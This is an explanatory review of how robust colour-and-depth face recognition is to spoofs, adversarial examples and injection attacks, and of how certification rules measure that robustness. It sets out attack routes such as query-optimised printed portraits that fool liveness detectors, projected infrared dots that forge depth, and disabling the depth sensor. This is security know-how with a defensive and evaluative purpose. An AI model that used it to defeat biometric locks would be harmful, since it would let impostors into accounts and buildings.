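# Robustness of multimodal face recognition to spoofing and adversarial attacks

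## Face recognition with several sensors, and the ways to fool it

Face recognition automatically compares a face in front of a camera with faces already on record. In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system compares the new image with a single record. Logins are verification, including those for phones, bank accounts and office doors. A person who tries to unlock a phone, for example, is claiming to be its owner. In identification, the person claims no identity, and the system searches a database for the closest face.

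People show their faces in public and post pictures of them online, so an attacker rarely has trouble finding a likeness. According to Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, most state-of-the-art systems without a specific countermeasure are fooled by tricks that an onlooker would easily notice, such as a photograph of the person being impersonated held up to the camera.

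Partly for this reason, manufacturers have added sensors. A multimodal system measures the face through more than one channel, such as visible light, near-infrared, depth or heat (papers also call a channel a "modality"). The most common pairing, RGB-D (red, green, blue and depth), combines a colour image with a depth map, in which each pixel holds a distance. Extra channels help the system recognise honest users in bad light or at odd angles. They may also improve security, because somebody who can copy a face in one channel must now copy it in the others as well. How much they improve it depends on what each channel measures and which decision uses it.

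### One login, step by step

*DepthFake* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence in RGB-D face recognition. A visible-light camera and an infrared camera capture a colour image and a depth map together. A neural network then finds the face in the colour image and returns the coordinates of a box around it. The system uses the same box to crop the depth map, without searching the map separately for a face.

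The spoof detector runs next and decides whether a live face is present, a task also called liveness detection or face anti-spoofing. It can pick up texture, edges, and the moiré stripes that appear when a camera photographs a screen in the colour image, and it checks the depth map for the three-dimensional shape of a face. Some detectors are active and require the person to blink or nod. Wu and colleagues concentrate on passive detectors, which work from a single capture and are popular on phones, smart locks and access-control devices because they need little computing power and no cooperation.

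If the detector passes the capture, the matcher takes over. Software has usually already aligned the face by locating the eyes, nose and mouth, then turning and scaling the image to a standard position. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential early matcher, from 98.87% to 99.63%. A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, often 512 of them. During training, the network sorts images of thousands of people by identity, which makes embeddings of the same person more similar and those of different people less similar. Engineers then discard the part that assigned identities and keep the part that produces embeddings, so the matcher works on an employee who never appeared in the training data.

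The lock stored one such arrow when the employee enrolled. To compare it with the new one, many systems take the cosine of the angle between them. With e₁ and e₂ for the two embeddings, the similarity score is

S = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖).

For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, an employee's enrolled embedding might be (0.6, 0.8) and today's capture (0.8, 0.6), both of length one. The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A colleague whose embedding is (1, 0) scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, the door opens for the employee but not for the colleague. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also more employees, so operators usually start with the rate of false matches they can tolerate, such as one in a million, and accept the resulting rate of wrongful refusals.

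When the spoof detector runs before the matcher, it can end the login by itself. *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) also describes a parallel arrangement, in which both components score the same capture and a rule merges the two scores into one. Depending on the rule, a very good match may then make up for doubtful liveness.

### What the sensors measure

An ordinary camera records the visible light that a face reflects. Its images are detailed, but they change with lighting and makeup. A near-infrared camera also records reflected light, at wavelengths slightly too long for the eye to see. Devices generally supply that light themselves, so the image stays much the same in a dark room. Both cameras produce intensity images, which record how much light each point of the face reflects. A thermal camera needs no light source because it records the infrared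 radiation that warm skin emits, at much longer wavelengths. Its pixel values follow the temperature of the surface. Researchers have collected face data in most combinations of these channels. WMCA, one of the datasets that Yu and colleagues list, covers 72 people in visible light, near-infrared, depth and thermal images.

A depth map contains distances, which in principle do not vary with lighting or skin tone. But cameras have to work out those distances from light, and Wu and colleagues name three ways to do this.

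Time-of-flight cameras measure how long infrared light takes to reach the face and return. If the tip of the nose is 30 mm nearer the camera than the cheeks, light reflected from it travels 60 mm less and returns about 0.2 nanoseconds sooner. Depth differences across the whole face produce time differences of about this size.

Stereo cameras use two lenses a few centimetres apart, so a point on the face appears at slightly different positions in the two images. This difference, called disparity, equals the distance between the lenses times the focal length, divided by the distance to the point. The hard part is finding the same point in both images, because a smooth cheek has few distinctive features. Livne, Aviv and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Depth in State-Of-The-Art Face Authentication?*, add that the measured depth is sensitive to the calibration of the two cameras.

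Structured light gets round the search for matching points by putting some there. A projector takes the place of one of the lenses and throws a fixed pattern of tens of thousands of infrared dots onto the face. In the factory, the infrared camera has stored the same pattern as it falls on a flat plane at a known distance. On a face, each dot lands a little to one side of its stored position, and the size of this shift gives the depth. Wu and colleagues derive the formula from similar triangles. Rearranged, it reads

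1/d = 1/d_ref − shift/(L f),

where d is the distance to the face at that dot, d_ref the distance of the factory plane, L the baseline between projector and camera, and f the focal length in pixels. The shift is the stored position minus the new one, also in pixels.

Take a camera with L f = 40,000 mm × pixels and a reference plane at 500 mm. A face at exactly 500 mm produces no shift. For the tip of the nose, at 470 mm, the formula gives

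shift = 40,000 × (1/500 − 1/470) ≈ −5.1 pixels.

The minus sign means that the dot moves in the direction that indicates a nearer surface. A different reference plane would change the nose and cheek shifts by the same amount, so they would still differ by about 5 pixels. At this distance, one pixel corresponds to roughly 6 mm of depth, so the camera must locate its dots to a fraction of a pixel to capture the shape of the lips and eyelids. At one metre, the same nose would produce a difference of little more than one pixel.

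According to Wu and colleagues, face authentication relies on structured light more than on the other two methods because it offers high resolution at low cost and visible light hardly disturbs it. The method calculates a shape from the positions of infrared dots seen by the camera. This matters for security because the calculation assumes that every dot came from the camera's own projector.

### Proof of life and proof of identity

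A second sensor channel can help establish that a face is alive or whose face it is. Product descriptions tend to call both uses 3D face recognition, but they present an attacker with very different obstacles.

In the standard design that Wu and colleagues describe, the system uses depth only to detect spoofs. The spoof detector reads both the colour image and the depth map, but the matcher compares only colour images, because their resolution is higher. The depth map therefore has to show a face, but not necessarily the enrolled person's face, and identification relies on the colour camera alone. Wu and colleagues tested only three commercial recognition services and one access-control device, so products sold as 3D may not all work this way.

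Matchers that use depth for identity also exist, mostly in research. *Depth as Attention for Face Representation Learning* (Uppal, Sepas-Moghaddam and colleagues, 2021) describes one that starts with two copies of a standard image network, one for the colour image and one for the depth map. Each copy divides its input into a 7 by 7 grid and describes every cell with a list of numbers, 512 for colour and 1,472 for depth. A further layer reduces both descriptions to 64 numbers per cell and multiplies them together, which highlights the places where colour and depth agree. From the product, the network computes a weight for each of the 49 cells, and the weights add up to one. It then multiplies each cell's colour description by that cell's weight and identifies the person from the result. This is an attention mechanism, a method that gives some parts of an input more influence than others. Here,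 depth helps give more weight to regions of the colour image such as the eyes, nose and mouth, but the depth features themselves never reach the final classifier.

Uppal and colleagues tested the design on Lock3DFace, a set of videos of 509 people filmed with a Kinect, Microsoft's consumer depth camera. They compared it with a version of the network that used only colour and one that simply joined the colour and depth features end to end. The table gives the share of faces each version identified correctly.

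| Test condition | Colour only | Colour and depth joined | Depth-guided attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned | 55.3% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
| Changed expression | 96.4% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Face partly covered | 78.6% | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Later session | 74.1% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Published average | 80.9% | 81.6% | 87.3% |

The published averages are higher than the mean of the four rows, presumably because they also include neutral faces, which are easy to recognise. Simply adding the depth features added 0.7 points. The full design added 6.4, most visibly for turned heads, where the colour image changes a great deal but the skull keeps its shape.

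Not all of that improvement can be credited to depth, because the full design also has a different attention mechanism and extra training objectives. In the same paper, a colour-only network that reweights its own features scored two to three points higher than a plain one in every condition. The improvement also depends heavily on the data. On KaspAROV, where people walk freely in front of the camera, colour alone reached 94.5%, joining the depth features added nothing, and the full design reached 95.3%. When Uppal and colleagues used thermal images instead of depth, on a small set of 51 people, average accuracy rose from 88.3% to 90.3%.

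*Two-Level Attention-based Fusion Learning for RGB-D Face Recognition* (Uppal, Sepas-Moghaddam and colleagues, 2020) found that depth alone identified people much less accurately than colour. On a dataset of 106 people, its network scored 94.1% with colour and 68.5% with depth. However, the depth half of the network was first trained on colour photographs and then saw rather few depth maps. *Confidence-Aware RGB-D Face Recognition via Virtual Depth Synthesis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a depth network on 4.9 million generated depth images of 10,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on real recordings. On Lock3DFace, this network identified 90.5% of faces from depth alone. The two percentages are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ, but they suggest that a shortage of training data caused a good part of the weakness of depth.

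Chen and colleagues also combine the channels differently. The colour network and the depth network each compare the new face with the stored one and produce a similarity score, and a small additional network estimates how far to trust each score on this particular capture:

S = c_colour × s_colour + c_depth × s_depth,

with both confidences c between 0 and 1. The combination identified 97.4% of the Lock3DFace test faces, on a different split of the data from the one in the table. For security this arrangement has something that depth-guided attention lacks. The new depth map counts as evidence of identity in its own right, at least when its confidence is not close to zero, so the wrong relief costs an impostor some similarity.

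All these percentages describe identification among a limited group of people. A result from Livne and colleagues is more relevant to logins. They gave a matcher the raw left and right images from a stereo camera, along with the position of the face in each, and let the network extract whatever geometry was useful. In a test on 1,809 people, with the threshold set to let through one impostor comparison in a million, a leading type of single-image matcher (ArcFace) wrongly refused 15.0% of genuine comparisons, and the stereo version refused 3.0%. With a second type of matcher, the figures were 13.3% and 3.8%. For that matcher, adding the second view reduced refusals to 6.3%, then adding the face positions reduced them to 5.0%, and also training the network to reconstruct a frontal view reduced them to 3.8%. Livne and colleagues never computed a depth map for the real faces. On synthetic faces,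 where the true depth was known, the stereo matcher did at least as well as a network that received that depth directly.

The same paper shows that the same pair of images can also be used to detect spoofs. A separate network, trained to distinguish real faces from simulated flat prints, detected 99.8% of real paper prints and 96.2% of screens while accepting 97.2% of live people. Since the training data contained no paper texture or screen glare, the network must have relied largely on geometry. Flat objects are the easy case for a geometric test, however, and the gains in matching, such as better handling of turned heads, were all measured on honest users, so they do not show that the matcher resists attacks better.

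### Spoofs, adversarial examples and injection attacks

A spoof is a physical artefact, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask, that an attacker shows to the sensor. The standards call this a presentation attack. Attackers need no access to the system's internals and little knowledge of them, which explains the method's popularity. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues sort spoofs by which aspects of a face they reproduce. A photograph reproduces its appearance, a video adds blinking and movement, and a mask adds shape, so a depth sensor alone is of little use against masks.

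In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds the software a false image or depth map, so no object needs to be in front of the camera. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues classify this as an indirect attack, meaning one that targets the system's inner modules, its stored records or the connections between them, and they leave the remedies to conventional computer security. That seems reasonable for a lock mounted on an office wall, but it is less reassuring when an attacker opens a bank account remotely using their own camera.

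Spoofs and injections differ in where the false data enters. Adversarial examples are a matter of how somebody made it. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines them as modified inputs that stay similar to the original while changing a model's prediction to one of the attacker's choosing. For a matcher with threshold τ, an attacker who starts from an image x and wants to pass for a target t looks for a change δ such that

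S(x + δ, t) > τ, with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

An optimisation procedure finds the perturbation δ, typically by following the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. In a multimodal system, each channel needs its own budget because brightness and depth are measured in different units. Most papers keep ε small enough that people wouldn't notice the change. At an unattended door, nobody is there to notice it, so the limit is more a convention for comparing attacks than a requirement for success.

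The inequality describes impersonation, the attempt to pass for a particular enrolled person. In evasion, the attacker tries not to be recognised, as someone on a watch list might, so the score has to fall below the threshold. Evasion is usually easier because the attacker can move in any direction away from their own stored embedding, whereas an impersonator has to get close to one particular person's embedding. Yu and colleagues, and Kilany and Mahfouz, call evasion "obfuscation", while NIST uses "evasion" for any attack with adversarial examples on a model in use, including impersonation.

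Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the score. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers study the case because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less. A query-based attacker can't see inside the model but can submit images and use the answers to adjust the next attempt. A cloud service that returns a confidence score with every reply gives this attacker much more information than a phone that says only yes or no and locks after a few failures. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example against a different model, to which they have full access, and hopes that it also works on the target. It often does, because networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Papers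 call both query-based and transfer attacks "black-box", but they differ in practice because a transfer attack may need only one attempt on the target.

Surveys commonly present spoofs and adversarial examples as separate categories, with spoofs in the physical world and adversarial examples in the digital one. Kilany and Mahfouz do so. A photograph from the work of Wu and colleagues shows why the line will not hold. Begin with a plain printed portrait of the employee, held up to the door. This is a spoof. The matcher has no objection to it, because it really is a picture of the employee, and only the spoof detector stands in the way. Now let the attacker alter the picture before printing it. Wu and colleagues had a search procedure try out changes and keep those that raised the confidence, as reported by the system, that the colour image showed a live person. The altered picture has to satisfy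 two conditions at once,

D(x + δ) > τ_live and S(x + δ, employee) > τ_match,

where D is the liveness score from the colour image. The second is the easier of the two, since the picture started out as the employee and the changes are small. Once printed, it is still a physical artefact in front of a sensor and therefore still a spoof. It is also an adversarial example, the work of a query-based attacker whose target was the spoof detector and not the matcher. Had the attacker sent the same altered picture to the software as a file, it would have been an adversarial example inside an injection attack, and no spoof at all.

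The print is still flat, so on its own it cannot fool a lock that also reads depth. Wu and colleagues had to forge the depth channel too, using infrared dots from their own projector.

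## How robustness is measured

The altered print in Wu and colleagues' experiment had to get past both a spoof detector and a matcher. These components have different error rates, and neither rate alone gives the probability that an attack gets past both.

### Rates for the parts and for the whole system

A matcher's false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two captures of the same person that score below the threshold. Livne and colleagues fixed the FMR at one in a million, and the refusals they reported were false non-matches. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) reserves two similar terms, false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR), for the whole system,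 where failed captures also count.

The false match rate (FMR) and false accept rate (FAR) are measured with impostors who show their own faces and do not try to resemble anyone else. The FAR therefore gives no information about deliberate attacks, according to *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for passwordless login. Even when the FMR is very low, a printed photo may get nearly as high a match score as the person it shows.

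The spoof detector has a different pair of rates. For spoofs of type i,

APCER_i = (spoofs of type i accepted as live) / (spoofs of type i shown),

and for honest users

BPCER = (live faces rejected as spoofs) / (live faces shown).

APCER and BPCER stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Neither depends on identity, so a mask that resembles nobody still counts as an error if the detector classifies it as a live face.

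Papers on spoof detection commonly combine the two into an average classification error rate, ACER = (APCER + BPCER)/2. However, APCER has one value for each spoof type, and the formula takes a single value. Suppose a detector accepts 0% of paper prints, 2% of screens and 30% of masks, and rejects 2% of live faces. Using the mean over the three types, APCER is 10.7% and ACER is 6.3%. Using the worst type, APCER is 30% and ACER is 16%. Some researchers might instead pool all the presentations, but then the result depends on how many of each type they recorded. With 1,000 prints, 1,000 screens and 100 masks, the detector accepts 50 of 2,100 spoofs, which gives an APCER of 2.4% and an ACER of 2.2%. Attackers choose which type of spoof to use, so the worst type is the relevant one for security.

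ACER also gives equal weight to the share of employees refused and the share of spoofs accepted. A detector has an ACER of 10% whether it accepts 20% of spoofs and refuses no employees, or accepts no spoofs and refuses 20% of employees. All of these rates depend on the threshold, so researchers who choose it after looking at the test data will report lower error rates than a lock would have with a threshold fixed in the factory. Reporting the APCER for each spoof type at a BPCER chosen beforehand avoids most of these problems.

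For the whole system, the usual measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). Testers present spoofs of an enrolled person and count how often the system accepts them as that person. Older papers use the name IAPMR, with "match" in place of "accept", and Android, Google's phone operating system, has a third name for it, spoof acceptance rate. If the detector runs before the matcher,

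IAPAR = P(detector passes the spoof) × P(matcher accepts it, given that the detector passed it).

If 30% of masks pass the detector and the matcher accepts half of those, the IAPAR is 15%. The matcher's acceptance rate must be measured on the spoofs that passed the detector, not in a separate test, because the masks that look most alive may also be the ones that look most like the victim. The matcher accepts nearly all good photographs that pass the detector, so their IAPAR is close to their APCER. For a mask that resembles nobody, APCER may be 100% and IAPAR zero. In the parallel arrangement that Yu and colleagues describe, a rule merges the liveness score with the match score. The system makes no separate liveness decision, so only the IAPAR describes how it behaves.

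People confuse these rates. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that critics objected to the 7% of spoofs that Android tolerates in its top security class and wanted an APCER closer to 1%. But Android's limit applies to the whole system, not just the spoof detector. A phone with a mediocre detector could meet it if the matcher rejected most of the masks that the detector missed. The critics may still be right that 7% is too much, particularly for photographs, where the distinction hardly matters.

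These rates do not show which channels the attacker forged. Biggio and colleagues study systems that combine several biometric characteristics, such as a face and a fingerprint. They call the acceptance rate under spoofing the spoof false acceptance rate (SFAR) and compute it separately for each set of attacked matchers. In the channels that the attacker does not forge, the sensors capture the attacker's own characteristics, so SFAR tests the matchers together with the rule that fuses their scores. The same method applies to a face measured in colour, near-infrared and depth. These three channels allow seven combinations of forged channels, each with its own SFAR for each type of spoof.

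Biggio and colleagues also mention a global FAR, which covers both impostors who use spoofs and those who don't. With a FAR of 0.01% and an SFAR of 20%, the global rate is about 0.2% if one impostor in a hundred uses a spoof, and about 10% if half do. The global rate depends mostly on a guess about how often impostors use spoofs, so the SFAR on its own is easier to interpret.

### The test rules in force

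Most laboratories refer to ISO/IEC 30107-3 (second edition, ISO, 2023), which sets out how to test spoof detection and report the results. It covers only attacks at the capture device. *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems* (Ramachandra and Busch, 2017) lists nine points at which an attacker can interfere with a face recognition system, and only one of them is the sensor. A laboratory can therefore follow the standard fully and have no result on injection attacks. A broader standard, ISO/IEC 19792 (ISO, 2025), gives principles for evaluating the security of a complete biometric system, though it also leaves out databases and communication lines.

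The FIDO rules apply these principles by setting pass marks. Version 4.1, which FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists as active, requires 14 spoof types, six from Level A (the simplest) and eight from Level B (those that take more skill or time). For each type, the laboratory makes one spoof of each of 15 enrolled people and presents it ten times, for 150 presentations per type and 2,100 in total. Manufacturers of login devices can aim for either of two limits, which apply to every spoof type: 7% (at most 10 acceptances in 150) or 15% (at most 22). The laboratory uses the same threshold for strangers, honest users and spoofs, so a manufacturer cannot use a strict threshold in one test and a lenient one in another.

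Android sorts phones into three classes by how often they accept spoofs, measured across all spoof types. It also limits the rates for Level A and Level B spoofs and for any single spoof type.

| Rule | All spoof types together | Any single type |
|---|---|---|
| Android, Class 3 (strongest) | 7% | 40%, with 7% strongly recommended |
| Android, Class 2 | 20% | 40%, with 20% strongly recommended |
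| Android, Class 1 | 30% | 40%, with 30% strongly recommended |
| FIDO Alliance, login devices, stricter limit | no limit | 7% |
| FIDO Alliance, login devices, looser limit | no limit | 15% |
| FIDO Alliance, remote identity checks | 4% | 7% |

The detector from the earlier example gets different results under different rules. Assume the matcher accepts every spoof the detector passes, so the system accepts 0% of prints, 2% of screens and 30% of masks. The system fails both FIDO limits because of the masks, but its average of 10.7% puts it in Class 2 under Android's rules. If masks are the only Level B type, their 30% rate exactly meets the Class 2 limit for that level.

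FIDO and Android also count failed captures differently. Suppose a tester shows a phone a spoof ten times, and the phone unlocks twice, refuses four times, and fails to capture a usable face four times. FIDO counts the failed captures as unsuccessful attacks, because some systems respond to spoofs this way, so the attack success rate is 20%. Android excludes tries in which the phone lacked the data to attempt a match, so the rate is 33%.

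Both figures are rates for single attempts. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker making five attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. Laboratories normally switch off the limit on repeated attempts during FIDO tests, so a buyer has to account for that limit separately.

For products that fuse several biometrics, or several sensors for the same one, FIDO laboratories make spoofs for all the channels. If the product collects all its samples before deciding, the laboratories present all the spoofs together. The rules mention attacks that combine a spoof in one channel with the attacker's own live characteristic in another only as a possible addition to future testing. Certification of such a three-channel system therefore measures SFAR for only one of the seven possible combinations of spoofed channels. The other six are not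 necessarily easier to stop, since a live attacker presents real warmth and depth to the sensors.

Injection attacks are measured much less. For remote identity checks, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to verify the documentation, but this does not measure how often attacks succeed. NIST (2025) completed the fourth revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines in August 2025, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the revision introduced requirements on detecting injected data. For spoofs, a comment by the vendor FaceTec quotes the 2024 draft as recommending an IAPAR below 15% and recommending, but not requiring, spoof detection for logins. FaceTec wanted spoof detection to be compulsory and the permitted rate to be zero. The 15% figure is evidence only of what NIST proposed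 in that draft, not of the limit in the final version.

### What a small trial can prove

If an attack has a true success rate p, it fails n independent times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an attack fails in all 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 9.5%. An attack with that success rate would still fail 30 times in a row in about one test out of twenty. It takes about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is below one in 10,000.

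That last number explains why FIDO's larger test of false acceptance uses 245 people, who form 29,890 pairs. FIDO actually works with an 80% bound, which for a clean record is roughly 1.61/n. The 30 clean attempts would then give about 5% instead of nearly 10%, so a bound means little unless the confidence level comes with it. (The FIDO document contradicts itself about which certificates carry the limit of one in 10,000. Its table ties the limit to the levels with 245 test subjects, but a later clause includes a level with only 25. The table is more plausible, since 25 people form 300 pairs, far too few for such a claim.)

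For spoofs, FIDO uses the measured acceptance rate without a confidence bound. A device that accepts 10 of 150 mask attempts has a measured rate of 6.7% and passes the 7% limit. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would be about 11%.

When a tester shows each of 15 masks ten times, the 150 presentations are not independent. A mask that fits the victim's features badly will probably fail all ten times. The extreme case is a video of a single attack, in which someone holds up one print for half a minute and the detector rejects all 1,000 recorded frames. Every frame shows the same print, held by the same person in the same light, so if the detector finds the paper's edge in the first frame, it will probably find it in the rest. A different print could fool the detector from the first frame on. The 1,000 rejections are therefore good evidence that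 the detector responds consistently to this print, but very little evidence of how it responds to prints in general.

A standard correction makes this more precise. Let m be the number of presentations per artefact and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two presentations of the same artefact. Then n presentations are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, every presentation counts in full. With ρ = 1, only the number of artefacts counts. At ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 frames of one print are worth two independent attempts, and FIDO's 150 presentations of 15 masks are worth 27. A test with a single print has the further weakness that ρ is unknown, because nothing in the data shows how much one print differs from another.

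FIDO has a good way to account for errors concentrated in a few people when it measures the false acceptance rate (FAR). If errors occur, a computer draws a new group of 245 people at random from the 245 who took part, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then draws from each person's comparisons, recalculates the FAR, and repeats the procedure at least 1,000 times. If all the errors come from two people who look alike, some of the new groups include them repeatedly and others leave them out, so the recalculated rates vary widely and the upper bound rises. Researchers could resample spoofs the same way, by artefact and by victim, and report the bound alongside the count.

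Making more attempts on the same people does not make up for testing too few people. Android recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, so that a measured success rate of 7% means a true rate between 2% and 12%, and calls for 385 attempts per person to achieve it. This number comes from 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385, which assumes a success rate near 50%. At 7%, about 100 attempts would be enough. But the protocol requires only ten different faces, and no number of attempts on ten people can show how often attacks would succeed on an eleventh. If success depended entirely on the victim's face, the upper bound on the true success rate would still be 26% after testing ten people without a single success.

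### Which attacks to test

In the easiest design, researchers train the detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another, with the same types of spoof in both. This measures how well the detector recognises known attacks. Researchers still have to split the data by person and by artefact, because the detector can memorise a print if frames of it appear in both parts. FIDO certification resembles this design in that the laboratory gives the vendor the recipes and materials for the chosen spoofs well in advance. However, four of the eight Level B types must suit the product's technology, so a depth camera should be tested with something more demanding than flat paper.

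To test how well a detector handles unseen attacks, researchers leave one attack type out of training and test on that type. With prints, screens and masks, this takes three runs, and averaging them can hide a bad result, just as ACER does. The difficulty of each run depends largely on how different the omitted type looks in the channel the detector uses. For a detector that uses depth and was trained on prints, a screen is not very different because both are flat, but a mask is. For a detector that uses only colour, the screen may well be the harder case, because it shows glare and stripes instead of paper texture.

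A third method is to train on one dataset and test on another. The people, cameras, lighting and spoofs then all change together, much as they do when a company installs a product at a new site, but one cannot tell from a poor result which change caused it. Systems with several channels are harder to test this way because both datasets must contain the same channels, and the same channel can differ between sensors. Depth maps from a time-of-flight camera, for example, have different noise and gaps from those of a structured-light camera, so the detector may start rejecting live people merely because the sensor has changed.

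All these designs use spoofs made without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and builds the attack against it. For instance, if the defence checks whether colour and depth agree, the attacker optimises the attack to pass that check too. A successful adaptive attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed one is weaker evidence in the claim's favour, because a more patient or inventive attacker might have succeeded. Even so, adaptive attacks test a security claim better than the other designs do, since real attackers are not limited to the spoofs in a dataset.

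Android's protocol is mildly adaptive. Testers first vary the spoof and its position to find the combination that unlocks the phone most reliably, then measure the success rate only for that combination. But the protocol concentrates on copies of the victim's face. It omits attacks with LEDs or patterns that do not copy a face, although it states that these could in principle work against depth-based systems. The infrared dots that Wu and colleagues projected seem to belong to this omitted group, so a phone could reach Class 3 without being tested against them.

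### Budgets for adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples generally reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. That goal may be to pass the spoof detector, to match an enrolled person, to do both, or to avoid a match altogether, and rates for different goals are not interchangeable. Papers also differ in which attempts they count. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 printed portraits before any manipulation. After the attack, it catches only 20 of those 80, and the 20 prints that passed before still pass. One paper may report 60 successes out of 80, or 75%, which isolates the effect of the manipulation. Another may report 80 out of 100, or 80%, which includes the 20 prints that passed without it.

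The success rate also depends on the perturbation budget ε, so a single figure such as "90% success" is only one point on a curve. At ε = 0, the curve starts at the system's ordinary error rate. For the best possible attack, it never falls as ε grows, because a change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. If the measured curve falls, or levels off far below 100% when the attacker may replace the entire input, the optimisation was probably too weak, and the system may be less robust than it looks.

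With two channels, each has its own budget, and the curve becomes a surface, ASR(ε_colour, ε_depth). Attacks on colour alone lie along the edge where ε_depth = 0, and attacks on depth alone lie along the edge where ε_colour = 0. Joint attacks lie between these edges. Colour budgets are usually measured in grey levels, where 8 out of 255 is about 3% of the range from black to white. Depth budgets are measured in millimetres.

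If the depth map is also rescaled to 256 levels and both channels are allowed a change of 8, the result depends on the range of distances that the 256 levels cover. If they span one metre, 8 levels are 31 mm, about as much as the tip of the nose stands out from the cheeks. If they span only the 200 mm around a face, 8 levels are 6 mm. An experimenter could therefore make depth look more or less robust by choosing the range.

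One could instead measure each budget in multiples of the sensor's noise, or as a fraction of the typical difference between two live people. These units are more sensible, but they do not make changes in the two channels equally hard to produce. A printer can alter the brightness of any small spot on paper. To alter one isolated depth pixel by 3 mm, an attacker has to disturb the sensor's light or shape a surface very finely, while a smooth bulge of 30 mm may need only a mask. A per-pixel limit does not reflect this difference. Any claim that depth is more robust than colour therefore depends on how many grey levels are treated as equivalent to a millimetre, and there is no natural choice. It is safer to give each budget in its own unit and report the success rate for several pairs of budgets, including those where one budget is zero.

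### A grid for robustness claims

The two most important differences between the tests described so far are which channels the attacker controls and what the attacker knows about the system. The grid below combines them for a lock that uses colour and depth. Knowledge increases from left to right, and each attacker keeps the resources of the one before. The entries give successes, independent attempts and the 95% upper bound for an imaginary manufacturer that claims in its brochure that the lock "resists spoofing".

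| Channels controlled | No model | Substitute model | Substitute model and answers to queries | Full knowledge of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 of 30, up to 9.5% | untested | untested | untested |
| Depth only | untested | untested | untested | untested |
| Colour and depth together | 2 of 30, up to 19.5% | untested | untested | untested |

Entries can be compared only if they also specify whether the attacker used a spoof or an injection, whether the attack had to pass the detector, the matcher or both, and the budget for each channel, if there was one. Single-channel rows must also specify what the other sensor captured, because a flat sheet of paper in front of the depth camera is much easier to reject than the attacker's own live face.

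Some of the empty cells can be filled by reasoning. An attacker who controls both channels can leave one alone, and an attacker with full knowledge can ignore that knowledge. An attack that succeeds in one cell would therefore also succeed in every cell to its right in the same row, and an attack that succeeds in either single-channel row would also succeed in the bottom row. Resistance carries over only in the opposite direction, so if the lock withstood the best possible attack in the bottom-right cell, it would withstand all the others through the same point of entry. The manufacturer's two results are both in the left-hand column, so they set no upper limit on the success of an attacker who has a model to practise on.

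## When two channels count as independent

A manufacturer with two test results and a grid full of gaps will probably fall back on an argument: the lock has two sensors, so an attacker has to fool both. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes this as a common belief about systems that combine several biometrics, and traces it to the expectation that an attacker must forge every trait the system checks. For a lock with colour and depth, the argument has four premises:

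1. The lock refuses entry whenever either channel looks wrong.
2. Under attack, the two channels fail independently.
3. An attacker has to forge each channel separately.
4. Forging a channel is costly.

There are two arguments that independent channels make spoofing harder. The first is that if 10% of spoofs pass the colour check and 10% pass the depth check, and the failures are independent, only 1% pass both. The second is that forging both channels takes an attacker more work than forging one. Both arguments assume that the lock stays closed if either channel looks wrong, but one can fail while the other holds. Somebody may find an easy way to forge depth even though the errors are independent. An expensive mask may tend to pass both checks or neither, in which case the errors are not independent.

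### The refusal rule and the price of a forgery

Many systems merge the channels' scores instead of requiring each channel to pass, and under some fusion rules an excellent score in one channel makes up for a poor score in another. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* simulated this with scores from 517 people on a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher. The threshold let in one ordinary impostor in a thousand. An impostor with a perfect copy of the victim's face, but their own finger, got in about 10% of the time. With a perfect copy of the fingerprint and their own face, the figure was about 70%. Each simulated attack changed only one score, so the channels were about as independent as they ever are. An impostor could still get in by faking one trait, because the system did not require both to match.

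A lock may also stop requiring a channel when it is unavailable. *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* (2025) points out that spoof detectors designed for several channels often have to work without infrared or depth images. If the lock then decides on colour alone, an attacker who can disable the depth camera needs to forge only the colour image.

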